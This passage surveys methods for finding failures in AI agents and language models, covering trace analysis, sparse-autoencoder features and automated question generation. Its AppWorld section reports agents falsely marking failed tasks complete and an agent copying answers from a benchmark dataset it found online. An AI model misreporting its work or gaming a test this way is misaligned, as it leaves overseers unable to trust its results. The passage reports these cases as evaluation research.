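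Checking traces against a fixed list finds only the failures on that list. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) presents a system from the AI data company Scale that instead starts from an open-ended question about a whole collection of traces. The traces are too long for a language model to read all at once, so the system stores them as data that its agents can search and count with Python.

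One agent, the Scout, reads small samples and suggests what might be going wrong. Another, the Investigator, checks each suggestion against the full collection and estimates how common the behaviour is. A third agent directs the work and writes a report that cites particular traces for every finding. This division of work resembles Zhong and colleagues' method for comparing sets of texts.

Some of the findings would be hard to spot in a single trace. In 17 traces from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, the agent tried to fix a problem by switching on a setting called "fullCalcOnLoad". The setting had no effect in the test environment, and all 17 runs failed. Any one of these attempts would have looked reasonable. Removing the setting would probably not have saved the runs, because the problem existed before the agent switched it on.

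On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents marked the task as complete in 50 of 51 failed traces. In 96% of the failed traces, the agent had checked whether its last command had run successfully but not whether the task was done. Elsewhere, an agent answering factual questions found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answer. The checker would have counted that run as a success, so a system that reads only failures would have missed it.

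Manglik and colleagues tested the reports in four ways. The most impressive result came from engineers who used them to improve the software around a spreadsheet agent, raising its score on held-out tasks by 30.4 percentage points, from 27.0% to 57.4%. Engineers who worked from an analysis by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score by 16.2 points.

The other tests show a smaller advantage or none. A model judge chose Insights Generator's reports in 77.9% of comparisons, mainly for their detailed mechanisms and evidence, but a detailed diagnosis can still be wrong. Human experts gave its reports about the same overall marks as the next-best system's. When a coding agent made the repairs, reports from three systems all led to pass rates between 81% and 84%, while an agent without a report had started to do worse by the third round. The post's claim that Insights Generator "led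 on every evaluation setting" is too strong, because two of the results were near ties.

The engineers' results are good evidence that the reports contained useful information, but not that every finding was correct, since an engineer can ignore a bad suggestion or fix a fault for the wrong reason.

### Broad categories and narrower mechanisms

An accurate category can still be too broad to help. In November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released AutoFA, an open-source toolkit for failure analysis that is meant to be more specific. The figures for AutoFA are less certain because they come second-hand from Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written article about NVIDIA's announcement.

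AutoFA first sorts failures with a fixed taxonomy from Scale. On BabyVision, a benchmark of visual tasks, 89% of the failures landed in a single category, "observation failure". This category gives a developer little new information, because misreading the picture is almost the same as failing a vision test. AutoFA therefore adds a coding agent that reads traces, suggests more specific mechanisms and writes a small Python program to detect each one. The agent added 13 categories.

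One of the new mechanisms is an inability to abstain. A model was asked which line on a chart stays above the others. It correctly concluded that no line did, but then reasoned that the answer to a benchmark question is usually the name of a line, and answered "yellow". It did this on all three attempts.

According to Barlark, this mechanism explains 26% of the failures on BabyVision. If that figure and the 89% refer to the same set of failures, at least 15% of those failures fall into both categories, because the two percentages add up to 115%. In those cases the broad category may have been wrong as well as vague, because a model that reads a picture correctly and then overrides that reading needs a different fix from one that misreads the picture.

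AutoFA found 31 good failure modes, compared with one for a baseline system. Its descriptions matched the behaviour in 78% to 90% of the cases reviewers checked, compared with 60% to 69% for the baseline. But when NVIDIA pooled all four visual benchmarks, both systems scored 0.75. A detector makes a claim easy to inspect and recheck on new traces, but a match shows only that the behaviour occurred. To link that behaviour to failure, someone also has to run the detector on successful traces.

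*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) also builds categories from the traces of the system under study. A language model may suggest common problems in advance, but a category stays on the list only if the traces support it. ProbeAgent, too, compares fixed categories with finer groups.

Any list of failures built from traces will miss those that were not in the sample. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) derives its taxonomy from 32 failures and reports that GPT-4 assigned failures to the categories with 82% accuracy. If a mechanism causes 5% of an agent's failures, the chance that it caused none of the 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%. With 100 failures, the chance falls to 0.6%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the advice of two practitioners, Orosz and Husain, to start with at least 100 traces, but notes that nobody has measured whether this is the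 right number. It also warns that the mix of failures in a study depends on its tasks and systems, so the percentages do not apply to other agents.

### When the model was right

AutoFA's finer categories also revealed failures that the model did not cause. According to Barlark, incorrect reference answers caused 11% of the failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Faults in the task or the grading accounted for 8% of failures across the four visual benchmarks.

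The blog post *running mmlu 5shot on nemotron nano omni with a dgx spark* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a question about which of confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity is not a classic security property. The usual three are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the model answered "correctness". The benchmark marked this wrong because its answer key has "availability".

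ErrorMap is poorly protected against faulty reference answers. It tells its judge that the model's answer is incorrect and shows it the faulty reference. It also shows the judge other models' "correct" answers, which reinforce the mistake because they match that reference. The judge may report that it found no error, but all this information pushes it towards inventing one. It might well conclude that the model "lacks knowledge of security principles".

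As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference answers are wrong. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will have about 12 correct answers marked wrong, which is 3% of its 412 recorded failures. A model that answers 95% correctly will have about 19 marked wrong, which is 28% of its 69 recorded failures.

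Agent benchmarks have more parts that can go wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* lists ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments as faults that a benchmark can record as the agent's failure. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of 1,100 failed coding runs, has a separate category for breakdowns between the model and its surroundings, including runs where the harness, the software that operates the agent, lost or damaged finished work. If developers blamed the model for those runs, they would try to fix the model instead of the harness.

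Careful readers can often agree on whether the agent or the task was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of a software engineering benchmark, reports an agreement of 0.929 between human annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried three models as judges with three levels of access. The best judge, which could run the code and tests instead of only reading the trace, came close to human agreement.

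### The first error and the real cause

Even when the agent is clearly at fault, there may be several reasonable answers to where it went wrong. Suppose an agent has to update prices in a spreadsheet. At step 4 it opens last year's file. At step 9 it ignores a warning that the dates do not match. At step 15 it overwrites the only copy of the new prices, after which it cannot complete the task.

ErrorMap takes the first major error, which would be step 4. AgentRx, presented in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, looks for the first step from which the agent cannot recover, which would be step 15. Someone interested in how agents respond to feedback would choose step 9. All three descriptions are true, but they suggest different repairs: better file selection for step 4, a backup before overwriting for step 15, and more attention to warnings for step 9.

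A similar difference appears in real traces. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares categories that a language model drew from traces on three benchmarks with a taxonomy made by human experts. The experts' taxonomy emphasizes early errors that distort later planning, while the model's categories emphasize agents that stop taking in feedback and keep repeating the original mistake. The study treats these accounts as complementary, which seems right, but anyone counting causes in a table has to choose one of them.

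Rules that detect errors involve similar choices. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, uses fixed rules to detect 18 failure modes and a model judge for six others that require an understanding of meaning. If an agent edits only some of the files that the reference solution changes, *LoLBench* counts this as evidence that the agent failed to find the right places in the code. But the agent might have followed a different, workable plan, so *LoLBench* treats such evidence as grounds for suspicion until further analysis.

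Model judges are also prone to hindsight bias. A judge given the fact that a run failed can nearly always pick out an odd step and produce a convincing account of how it led to the failure. Several judges may even agree on the account, because they read the same trace and flag the same steps as suspicious. A language model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a stricter approach, which is to hold the record before a suspected error fixed and ask whether the observed path could still have produced the later failure. In the spreadsheet example, the question is whether the agent would have succeeded if it had heeded the warning at step 9. It might have gone back for the right file or opened another wrong one. The trace contains only what the agent did after ignoring the warning, so a reader can only guess. To find out,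 someone would have to restart the agent from step 9 with that one action changed, several times, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

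## Finding weak concepts from a language model's internal features

Outputs and traces don't show what happens inside a model, so some researchers measure its internal activity as it processes questions and use the measurements to find groups of questions on which it does badly. EvalTree relies on another language model to name the skill each question needs, whereas internal features could in principle pick out groups that nobody would have thought to name.

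### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it often plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that converts this list into a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from the long one. Its training minimizes

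reconstruction error + λ × penalty for non-zero entries

where a higher λ gives fewer non-zero entries but a less accurate reconstruction. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. To find out which, they usually show a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and ask it to write a label.

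### The formulas behind Competency Gaps

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features to look for weaknesses in both models and benchmarks. Their method, Competency Gaps, first measures how active a feature is on each question:

activation score = sum of the feature's activations over all tokens ÷ number of tokens

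If a feature's activations add up to 30 over a question of 50 tokens, its score is 0.6. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long questions from dominating the results.

The next formula measures how much of a concept a benchmark contains:

benchmark coverage = sum of the feature's activation scores over all questions ÷ the same sum for an average feature

A value of 1 means the concept is as prominent as the average concept. Despite its name, this measure is not the share of errors that a failure pattern covers.

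For a model's performance on a concept, Bohacek and colleagues calculate an accuracy that gives more weight to questions on which the feature is more active:

weighted accuracy = sum of (activation score × result) ÷ sum of activation scores

The result is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or a value in between if the benchmark gives partial credit. Suppose a feature labelled "cooking times" is active on three questions.

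| Question | Activation score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How long a roast needs at a given temperature | 0.6 | 0 |
| When to start dinner so that it is ready by seven | 0.3 | 1 |
| How many eggs a recipe needs for six people | 0.1 | 1 |

The weighted accuracy is (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 40%. The model got two of the three questions right, an ordinary accuracy of 67%, but the roast question it got wrong has more weight than the other two together. For a feature equally active on all three questions, such as one for question marks, the weighted accuracy would also be 67%.

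Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by averaging a feature's weighted accuracy over all the benchmarks on which it is active. They acknowledge that a feature may score low only because it is active on hard questions. A feature for integral signs, for example, would be most active on advanced mathematics problems, which a model may get wrong for reasons unrelated to integrals.

### What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

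Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They used an existing autoencoder with about 45,000 labelled features, from the interpretability company Goodfire.

A few features had benchmark coverage far above the average, and most were well below it. One of the top ten features was labeled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", although none of the ten benchmarks is about football. The formula compares raw activations, so a feature whose activations tend to be large will look well covered even if its concept is rare.

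The ten benchmarks missed 314 features entirely, about 1% of the dictionary. Many of these concern the assistant's own conduct, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". This may be partly because the method measures activations on the benchmarks' questions, while an assistant explains itself in its answers.

Other gaps in benchmarks are better supported. Bohacek and colleagues used features from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to find combinations of concepts that rarely appeared in MMLU. These suggested that MMLU had no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. They also found little about compilers or computer security in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs drawn from twelve projects, none of which is in either field.

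Llama did best on features related to programming and to offering help, such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". The features it did worst on included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and features about cooking times, checking for palindromes and the plus sign. Bohacek and colleagues also report a weakness in appeals to intuition, one they say nobody had studied before.

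Bohacek and colleagues formally define a "model gap" as a feature whose average weighted accuracy is practically zero. More than 8,000 of Llama's features met this definition, but it sets no minimum number of questions. A feature active on only two questions counts as a gap if the model gets both wrong, which happens by chance 16% of the time for a model with 60% accuracy (0.4 × 0.4). For some of the other models they tested, they sensibly listed only features that were active on at least 50 questions and five benchmarks.

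To check that the scores were stable, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. Llama's weighted accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.014. However, this check cannot expose a gap that comes from two unlucky answers, because the score stays at zero if one is left out. Testing the weak features on new questions would have been more informative.

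### What it means to recover a known weakness

Bohacek and colleagues' method recovered weaknesses already described in the literature, which they count as validation. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Their evidence is that features for agreeable behaviour scored high, while features for refusing requests and setting boundaries scored low.

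The link to sycophancy is weak because the scores measure accuracy on benchmark questions that activate these features. A low score for "politely reject" does not show that Llama is bad at rejecting requests. A researcher could test for sycophancy by having users state a false belief and counting how often the model agrees.

Recovering a known weakness shows that a method can detect something real, but a method that labeled everything weak would also recover every known weakness. Bohacek and colleagues compared their results with those of AutoDetect, an earlier system that uses language models to write and grade test questions in 116 categories. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 categories. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of those, but it also flagged all 73 others, for a total of 115. For Gemma 2 2B, another small model, it flagged all 116.

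This near-perfect agreement therefore provides almost no evidence that the method can tell weak categories from strong ones. A language model had matched each category to several features, and a category could count as weak even if some of its features were not weak.

Bohacek and colleagues tested one gap more directly in a small experiment on Qwen3-4B. The feature "Foreign languages, names" had a low score, so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. With so few runs, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no version with common English names, so names of any kind might have made the problem harder. It is still the right kind of test, because it changes the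 suspected cause and keeps the rest of the problem the same.

### Comparing two models word by word

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find where one language model predicts text better than another. It represents each word by a 768-number embedding from a third model, Longformer, together with the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word in its context. The embedding captures how the word is used, and the probabilities show which model predicted it better. The method does not use the internal features of either compared model.

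The researchers trained an autoencoder with 3,000 features on about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers. Its input for each word combined the two models' probabilities with 768 other numbers. They scaled up the probabilities to 70% of the input's total size so that the other numbers would not drown them out. For each feature, they took up to 50 of the words on which it was most active. They kept the feature if the models' probabilities for these words typically differed by more than 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups of words and checked the labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones.

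The resulting groups are much narrower than school subjects. One covers the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another covers exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect, while models trained for chat were better at conversational phrases.

BehaviorBox also found differences between models that overall perplexity did not show. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9 and the original 9.9, yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. The Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but BehaviorBox found more features separating them than it did for any other pair.

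These features show differences in prediction, not failures in the usual sense. A model can give a low probability to the author's next word and still write a good sentence of its own. The method also chooses groups partly by the gap in probabilities and then measures the gap on the same words, so the measured gaps are probably too large.

Tjuatja and Neubig tested some of the features on new text. They had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B each write 500 passages, then checked whether eight words or symbols from the features were more common in the writing of the model predicted to use them more. Six were, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Only three (tabs, "https" and commas) would pass a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, but that is still far more than chance would produce. BehaviorBox can therefore find real differences in style between models, though the experiment did not test which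 model wrote better.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

Competency Gaps and BehaviorBox both need results for the questions or words that they sort. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong before testing it on them. For example, a model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of *1984*'s author.

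Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its activations. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Lu and colleagues propose that two concepts with similar directions interfere when the model has to use both at once. For two concepts, their interference score is

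interference = ½ × |cosine of the angle between the two directions|

This gives 0 for directions at right angles, 0.25 for directions 60 degrees apart and 0.5 for identical directions. Lu and colleagues take the directions from the model's activations on the two simple questions, without a sparse autoencoder. Before measuring the angle, they subtract the average activations of similar prompts, because otherwise a prompt's format and subject would largely determine its direction.

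They then rank the combinations from highest to lowest interference and check how many of the top ones fail. They score the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real failures among the combinations flagged so far, averaged down the ranking. A random ranking would score about the same as the model's failure rate, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
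|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts asked in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts asked in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts asked in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The last three rows come from tests that combine a fact with a language. These tests use activations from the English question and from ordinary text in the other language. The ranking beat chance in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 tests on two other models. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through English.

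A ranking like this could help a developer decide which questions to write or translate first. It is much too weak to predict whether a particular question will fail, since the correlation between interference and correct answers on Llama's two-step questions was only −0.21. The method also needs some testing in advance. Lu and colleagues used results from 10% of the combinations to choose which layer to read, and they kept only two-step questions whose parts the model could both answer separately.

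The result also depends on subtracting averages. Without this step, the score for Llama's two-step questions fell to 0.778, just below chance, and higher interference went with more right answers instead of fewer. Lu and colleagues explain that different groups of prompts have different typical angles and failure rates, which hides the pattern within each group. This is plausible, but in their main experiments they identified the groups by looking at plots, so their choice of groups could have happened to favour the theory.

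The experiments do not establish that interference causes the errors, since nobody changed an angle to see whether the errors changed too. Some concepts may have similar directions because they appear in similar training texts, and those texts may make the combination hard for another reason. Lu and colleagues examined this with 75 small models trained on the same artificial commands, such as "jump twice", from different random starting points. Counting from the worst, a model's own angles ranked 42nd out of 75 on average, compared with the 38th expected if they were no more informative than another model's. A model's angles therefore contain some information specific to that model, but most of their predictive value seems to come from what the models share.

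### How reliable the features are

The main objection to diagnosing a model from its features is that a feature may not correspond to a single concept. Language models generate the feature labels from examples, and these labels can be misleading. One of Llama 3.1 8B's weak features was labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model cannot process images. Bohacek and colleagues had to read the underlying texts to learn that the feature was active on photo-editing scripts, tutorials and image metadata.

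*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six common measures of autoencoder quality. One measure tests a feature's label by having a second language model use it to predict when the feature will be active. Its scores barely changed when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder. But Chanin could not check the measure against features whose meaning was known, because the artificial features used for that check have no meaning in words. Even a label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may not explain why the model fails on questions that activate it.

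Two of the other measures could give an autoencoder a worse score the longer it trained. The most reliable of the six was still poor at distinguishing autoencoders of similar design. A researcher with several autoencoders for the same model therefore has no dependable way to choose the best one for finding weaknesses.

The choice matters because dictionaries of different sizes divide concepts differently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and that many features are combinations of others. For instance, they could split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

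They illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If a model had trouble with blue objects, the small dictionary would have one weak feature. The large one would split the weakness across three features, each with fewer questions to measure it.

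Bohacek and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features from one training run to the next. To test their own method, they analysed Llama again using Gemma's activations and autoencoder. The two analyses agreed on broad themes but not on individual features. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" in one corresponded to "Dates and numeric sequences" in the other. The agreement supports the themes, but it weakens the case for using the tested model's own features, since another model's features produced similar ones.

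*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many features in small dictionaries also appear in all larger ones, and that autoencoders trained on different datasets share the features that are common in both datasets. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, but they came from two embedding models, not from models that write text. If the result holds more widely, features for common concepts should be fairly dependable and features for rare concepts less so. Rare concepts also have the fewest benchmark questions to test them.

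Other researchers question an assumption behind both sparse autoencoders and Adversarial Concept Search, that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two directions that produced one task each, but whose sum produced an unrelated task. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a model's own neurons are usually understandable without a second network to translate them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which built the autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used for Llama. The formula for weighted accuracy would work just as well with neurons, and the result would then not depend on how an autoencoder was trained.

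Even a perfectly labelled dictionary would contain many features that do not matter for a given benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues used a model to judge which of Llama's features could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. The share of relevant features ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 34.5% for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy. The irrelevant features still receive scores, and with tens of thousands of features, many will score low by chance. Competency Gaps does not correct for this, though its users can restrict the analysis to the relevant features.

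Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a weakness in a concept that has no feature in the autoencoder's dictionary. A larger dictionary helps if the autoencoder missed a concept that the model represents, but not if the model never learned the concept and is therefore especially likely to fail on it.

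## Writing new questions to search for a language model's failures

Most of the methods described so far sort existing questions, so they cannot find a weakness that no benchmark question tests. In other systems, a language model writes new questions, and the tested model's answers determine what to ask next. These systems can follow up a suspicious result with as many similar questions as their budget allows. However, nobody has reviewed the questions beforehand, so a recorded failure may come from a bad question or a wrong reference answer.

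*AUTODETECT* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the early system that Bohacek and colleagues used as a comparison, divides the search for failures among three agents. The Examiner breaks a task such as mathematics into a list of points to test. The Questioner writes five questions on each point, then writes more after seeing which earlier ones drew the worst answers. The Assessor reads the bad answers and suggests new points to test. GPT-4 supplies the reference answers and scores each of the tested model's answers out of ten, and a score of three or below counts as a failure.

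GPT-3.5-turbo failed 36.1% of its questions. Three annotators checked 150 items drawn from all the tested models and found 98% of the questions reasonable, but 12.7% of GPT-4's reference answers wrong. If that rate holds for GPT-3.5-turbo's questions, about 13 in every 100 had a wrong reference answer, so up to about a third of the 36 failures recorded per 100 questions could be false. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

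### How ProbeLLM decides what to ask

ProbeLLM, a system by Huang and colleagues, starts from benchmark questions that the tested model gets wrong and searches for more failures both broadly and locally. If the model gives the wrong year for a treaty, a broad search might move to chemistry, while a local search would ask about other treaties or other details of the same one.

For a broad question, ProbeLLM clusters the earlier questions, takes the most central one from each cluster, and prompts the question writer to find a topic unlike any of them. For a local question, the writer makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name.

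ProbeLLM divides its budget between the two by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each question is a node in a tree, and the questions written from it are its branches. For each branch, ProbeLLM counts the questions tested and the failures among them, then calculates

selection score = failures ÷ questions + β × √(ln(questions at the parent) ÷ questions)

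The first term is the branch's failure rate. The second is a bonus for branches with few tests so far, and β sets its size. Suppose β is 0.5 and ProbeLLM has tested 20 questions, 16 broad and 4 local.

| Search | Questions | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 16 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.216 | 0.841 |
| Local | 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.933 |

ProbeLLM writes a local question next because it has tried so few, even though the model has failed them less often. If the model answers correctly, the local score drops to 0.790 and the broad score rises to 0.843, so ProbeLLM switches back to broad questions. If the model answers incorrectly, the local score rises to 0.990 and ProbeLLM continues with local questions. After choosing between local and broad, ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

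Under the formula, ten failures with the same cause raise the score as much as ten with different causes. Huang and colleagues state a goal that would prevent this by capping how many failures count towards each pattern, but they found it hard to optimize directly. Variety depends mostly on the instructions for broad questions.

They also offer a proof that local search will confirm a pattern. If a model has at least probability p of failing each question near a known failure, then it will fail at least one of n such questions with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3 and five questions, that is 83%. But a second failure nearby is weak evidence of a pattern, because a model that fails 30% of all questions would also fail at least one of five unrelated questions 83% of the time.

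### From failures to descriptions

The question writer can search the web and run Python to construct a question and work out its answer. If its code fails, it gets up to three more attempts before ProbeLLM discards the question. These tools help most in areas where a model's memory is least reliable, such as exact arithmetic and obscure facts.

ProbeLLM then clusters the failures, using embeddings that include both the question and a description of the error. To describe a cluster, it gives a language model a few central failures, which show the typical mistake. It also includes failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs are meant to show where the weakness stops.

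ProbeLLM found one failure pattern in database design. The tested model had to arrange data on books and authors so that no fact appeared twice. It correctly created a separate table for authors but left an author column in the table of books. A language model given only failures like this to describe might write "bad at database design". Adding a similar task that the tested model solved could show that it has trouble only when several rules apply at once.

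Zhong and colleagues' method also compares failures with successes, but it draws both from the whole set, so they may differ in many irrelevant ways. ProbeLLM's closer pairs should give more precise descriptions. However, ProbeLLM does not use these descriptions to write new questions and check whether the model fails them, although it already has everything required to do so.

### Error rates and what affects them

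Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with starting questions from five benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, ProbeLLM ran 100 tests, each costing less than ten cents, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions. The table shows the percentage of generated questions that each of four models got wrong. SuperGLUE tests language understanding, MBPP contains short Python problems, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a scene, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

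| Starting benchmark | GPT-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | 38 | 68 | 86 |
| SuperGLUE | 31 | 46 | 50 | 71 |
| MBPP | 32 | 54 | 62 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 46 | 43 | 59 | 75 |
| TruthfulQA | 40 | 38 | 54 | 78 |

These numbers mainly measure how well the search finds questions that a model gets wrong. They do not mean that Llama fails 86% of ordinary academic questions. Some of the patterns are also very narrow. For example, one of the patterns found for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which few users will ask about.

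The error rates also depend heavily on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got an average of 31% wrong over four benchmarks when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. On questions based on MBPP, its error rate rose from 20% to 71%. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM "scales with stronger generators", but Llama, the weaker of these two writers, produced the higher error rates. Llama may have written harder questions or supplied more incorrect reference answers. A separate human check of its questions would have shown which, but the paper reports none.

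Llama 3.1 8B had a higher error rate on ProbeLLM's questions than on AutoDetect's from every starting benchmark, with GPT-5.2 writing the questions for both systems. The error rates were 86% against 67% for MMLU and 90% against 46% for MBPP. However, Huang and colleagues ran their own version of AutoDetect, which started from a handful of benchmark questions instead of the Examiner's list and stopped after at most three rounds. It also counted failures differently, as scores of one or two out of five.

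ProbeLLM's advantage could come from the tree search, the tools or the way it counts failures. Testing a version that kept the tools but chose its next question at random would help to separate these, but Huang and colleagues do not report such a test. They did find that questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates for four of the five benchmarks.

HDBSCAN left many failures ungrouped: 32% of Grok 4.1 Fast's, 37% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 51% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. AutoDetect did worse, with 61% ungrouped on Llama. Huang and colleagues call these failures noise, but some may belong to real weaknesses that the search found only once or twice.

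The groups depend partly on the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering for four models with different minimum group sizes and density requirements. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average. Huang and colleagues describe this as consistently high, but at the lower end, nearly half the settings separate a typical pair.

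### What people found when they checked ProbeLLM

Five annotators, four of them doctoral students and one an undergraduate in computer science, each rated every item in a sample of ProbeLLM's output.

| What the annotators judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The question is answerable | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| The judge's verdict is right | 100% |
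| Which of five failures comes from another pattern | 93.3% chosen correctly |
| The description is faithful to the failures | 4.3 out of 5 |
| The description is specific | 4.4 out of 5 |
| The description is useful for diagnosis | 4.5 out of 5 |

The fifth row is the most impressive, since guessing would give 20%. It shows that the groups are distinct, though a person could often spot the odd one out from its topic alone. Huang and colleagues do not state how many items the annotators rated or how much they agreed, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

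The judge's perfect score is only partly reassuring, because the annotators decided whether the model's answer matched the reference, which is usually easy. If the reference is wrong, a judge can get every comparison right and still record a false failure.

The annotators found that 6.4% of the reference answers were not correct. Grok 4.1 Fast failed about 40% of its questions, so up to 16% of its recorded failures could be false (6.4 ÷ 40). For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed about 80%, the limit is 8%. A recorded failure is more likely to be real here than in AutoDetect. But the annotators rated questions of all kinds, and rating a sample of only the recorded failures would have measured the share of false ones directly.

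### Searching Wikipedia for facts a model gets wrong

One way to get more reliable answers is to take them from an outside source. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for facts that a model does not know. Testing every paragraph would be far too expensive, so their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), uses the errors it has already found to choose what to test next.

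SEA starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 subjects. For each paragraph, GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions, some of them rewordings of others, so that a failure doesn't depend on one phrasing. If the tested model gets more than half wrong, the paragraph counts as a "source error". SEA then finds the paragraphs most similar to the source errors, tests 40 of them, and repeats. It also records which source errors led to which, and stops searching from those whose descendants have an average error rate below 50%. Twenty steps use 20,000 questions.

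With SEA, the average error rate across eight models was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier system that writes questions on chosen topics from retrieved pages. Song and colleagues also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. That comparison is much weaker because it counts paragraphs for SEA but whole tasks for Automated Capability Discovery.

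The best evidence for SEA comes from a test on four models in which Song and colleagues picked paragraphs at random instead of by similarity to earlier errors. With random picks, the error rate barely rose over the 20 steps. Since picking paragraphs similar to earlier errors did help, gaps in factual knowledge must cluster by subject.

But many of these gaps are common to several models. On the questions that SEA found for DeepSeek-V3, that model scored 49% and six others scored between 35% and 56%. Some gaps seem more specific to one model. On the questions found for GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 60% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 69%.

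Five students compared 1,000 of the questions with their source paragraphs and found every answer present and correct, so the true rate of missing or wrong answers is probably below 0.3%. A question could pass this check and still be unclear to someone who cannot see the paragraph.

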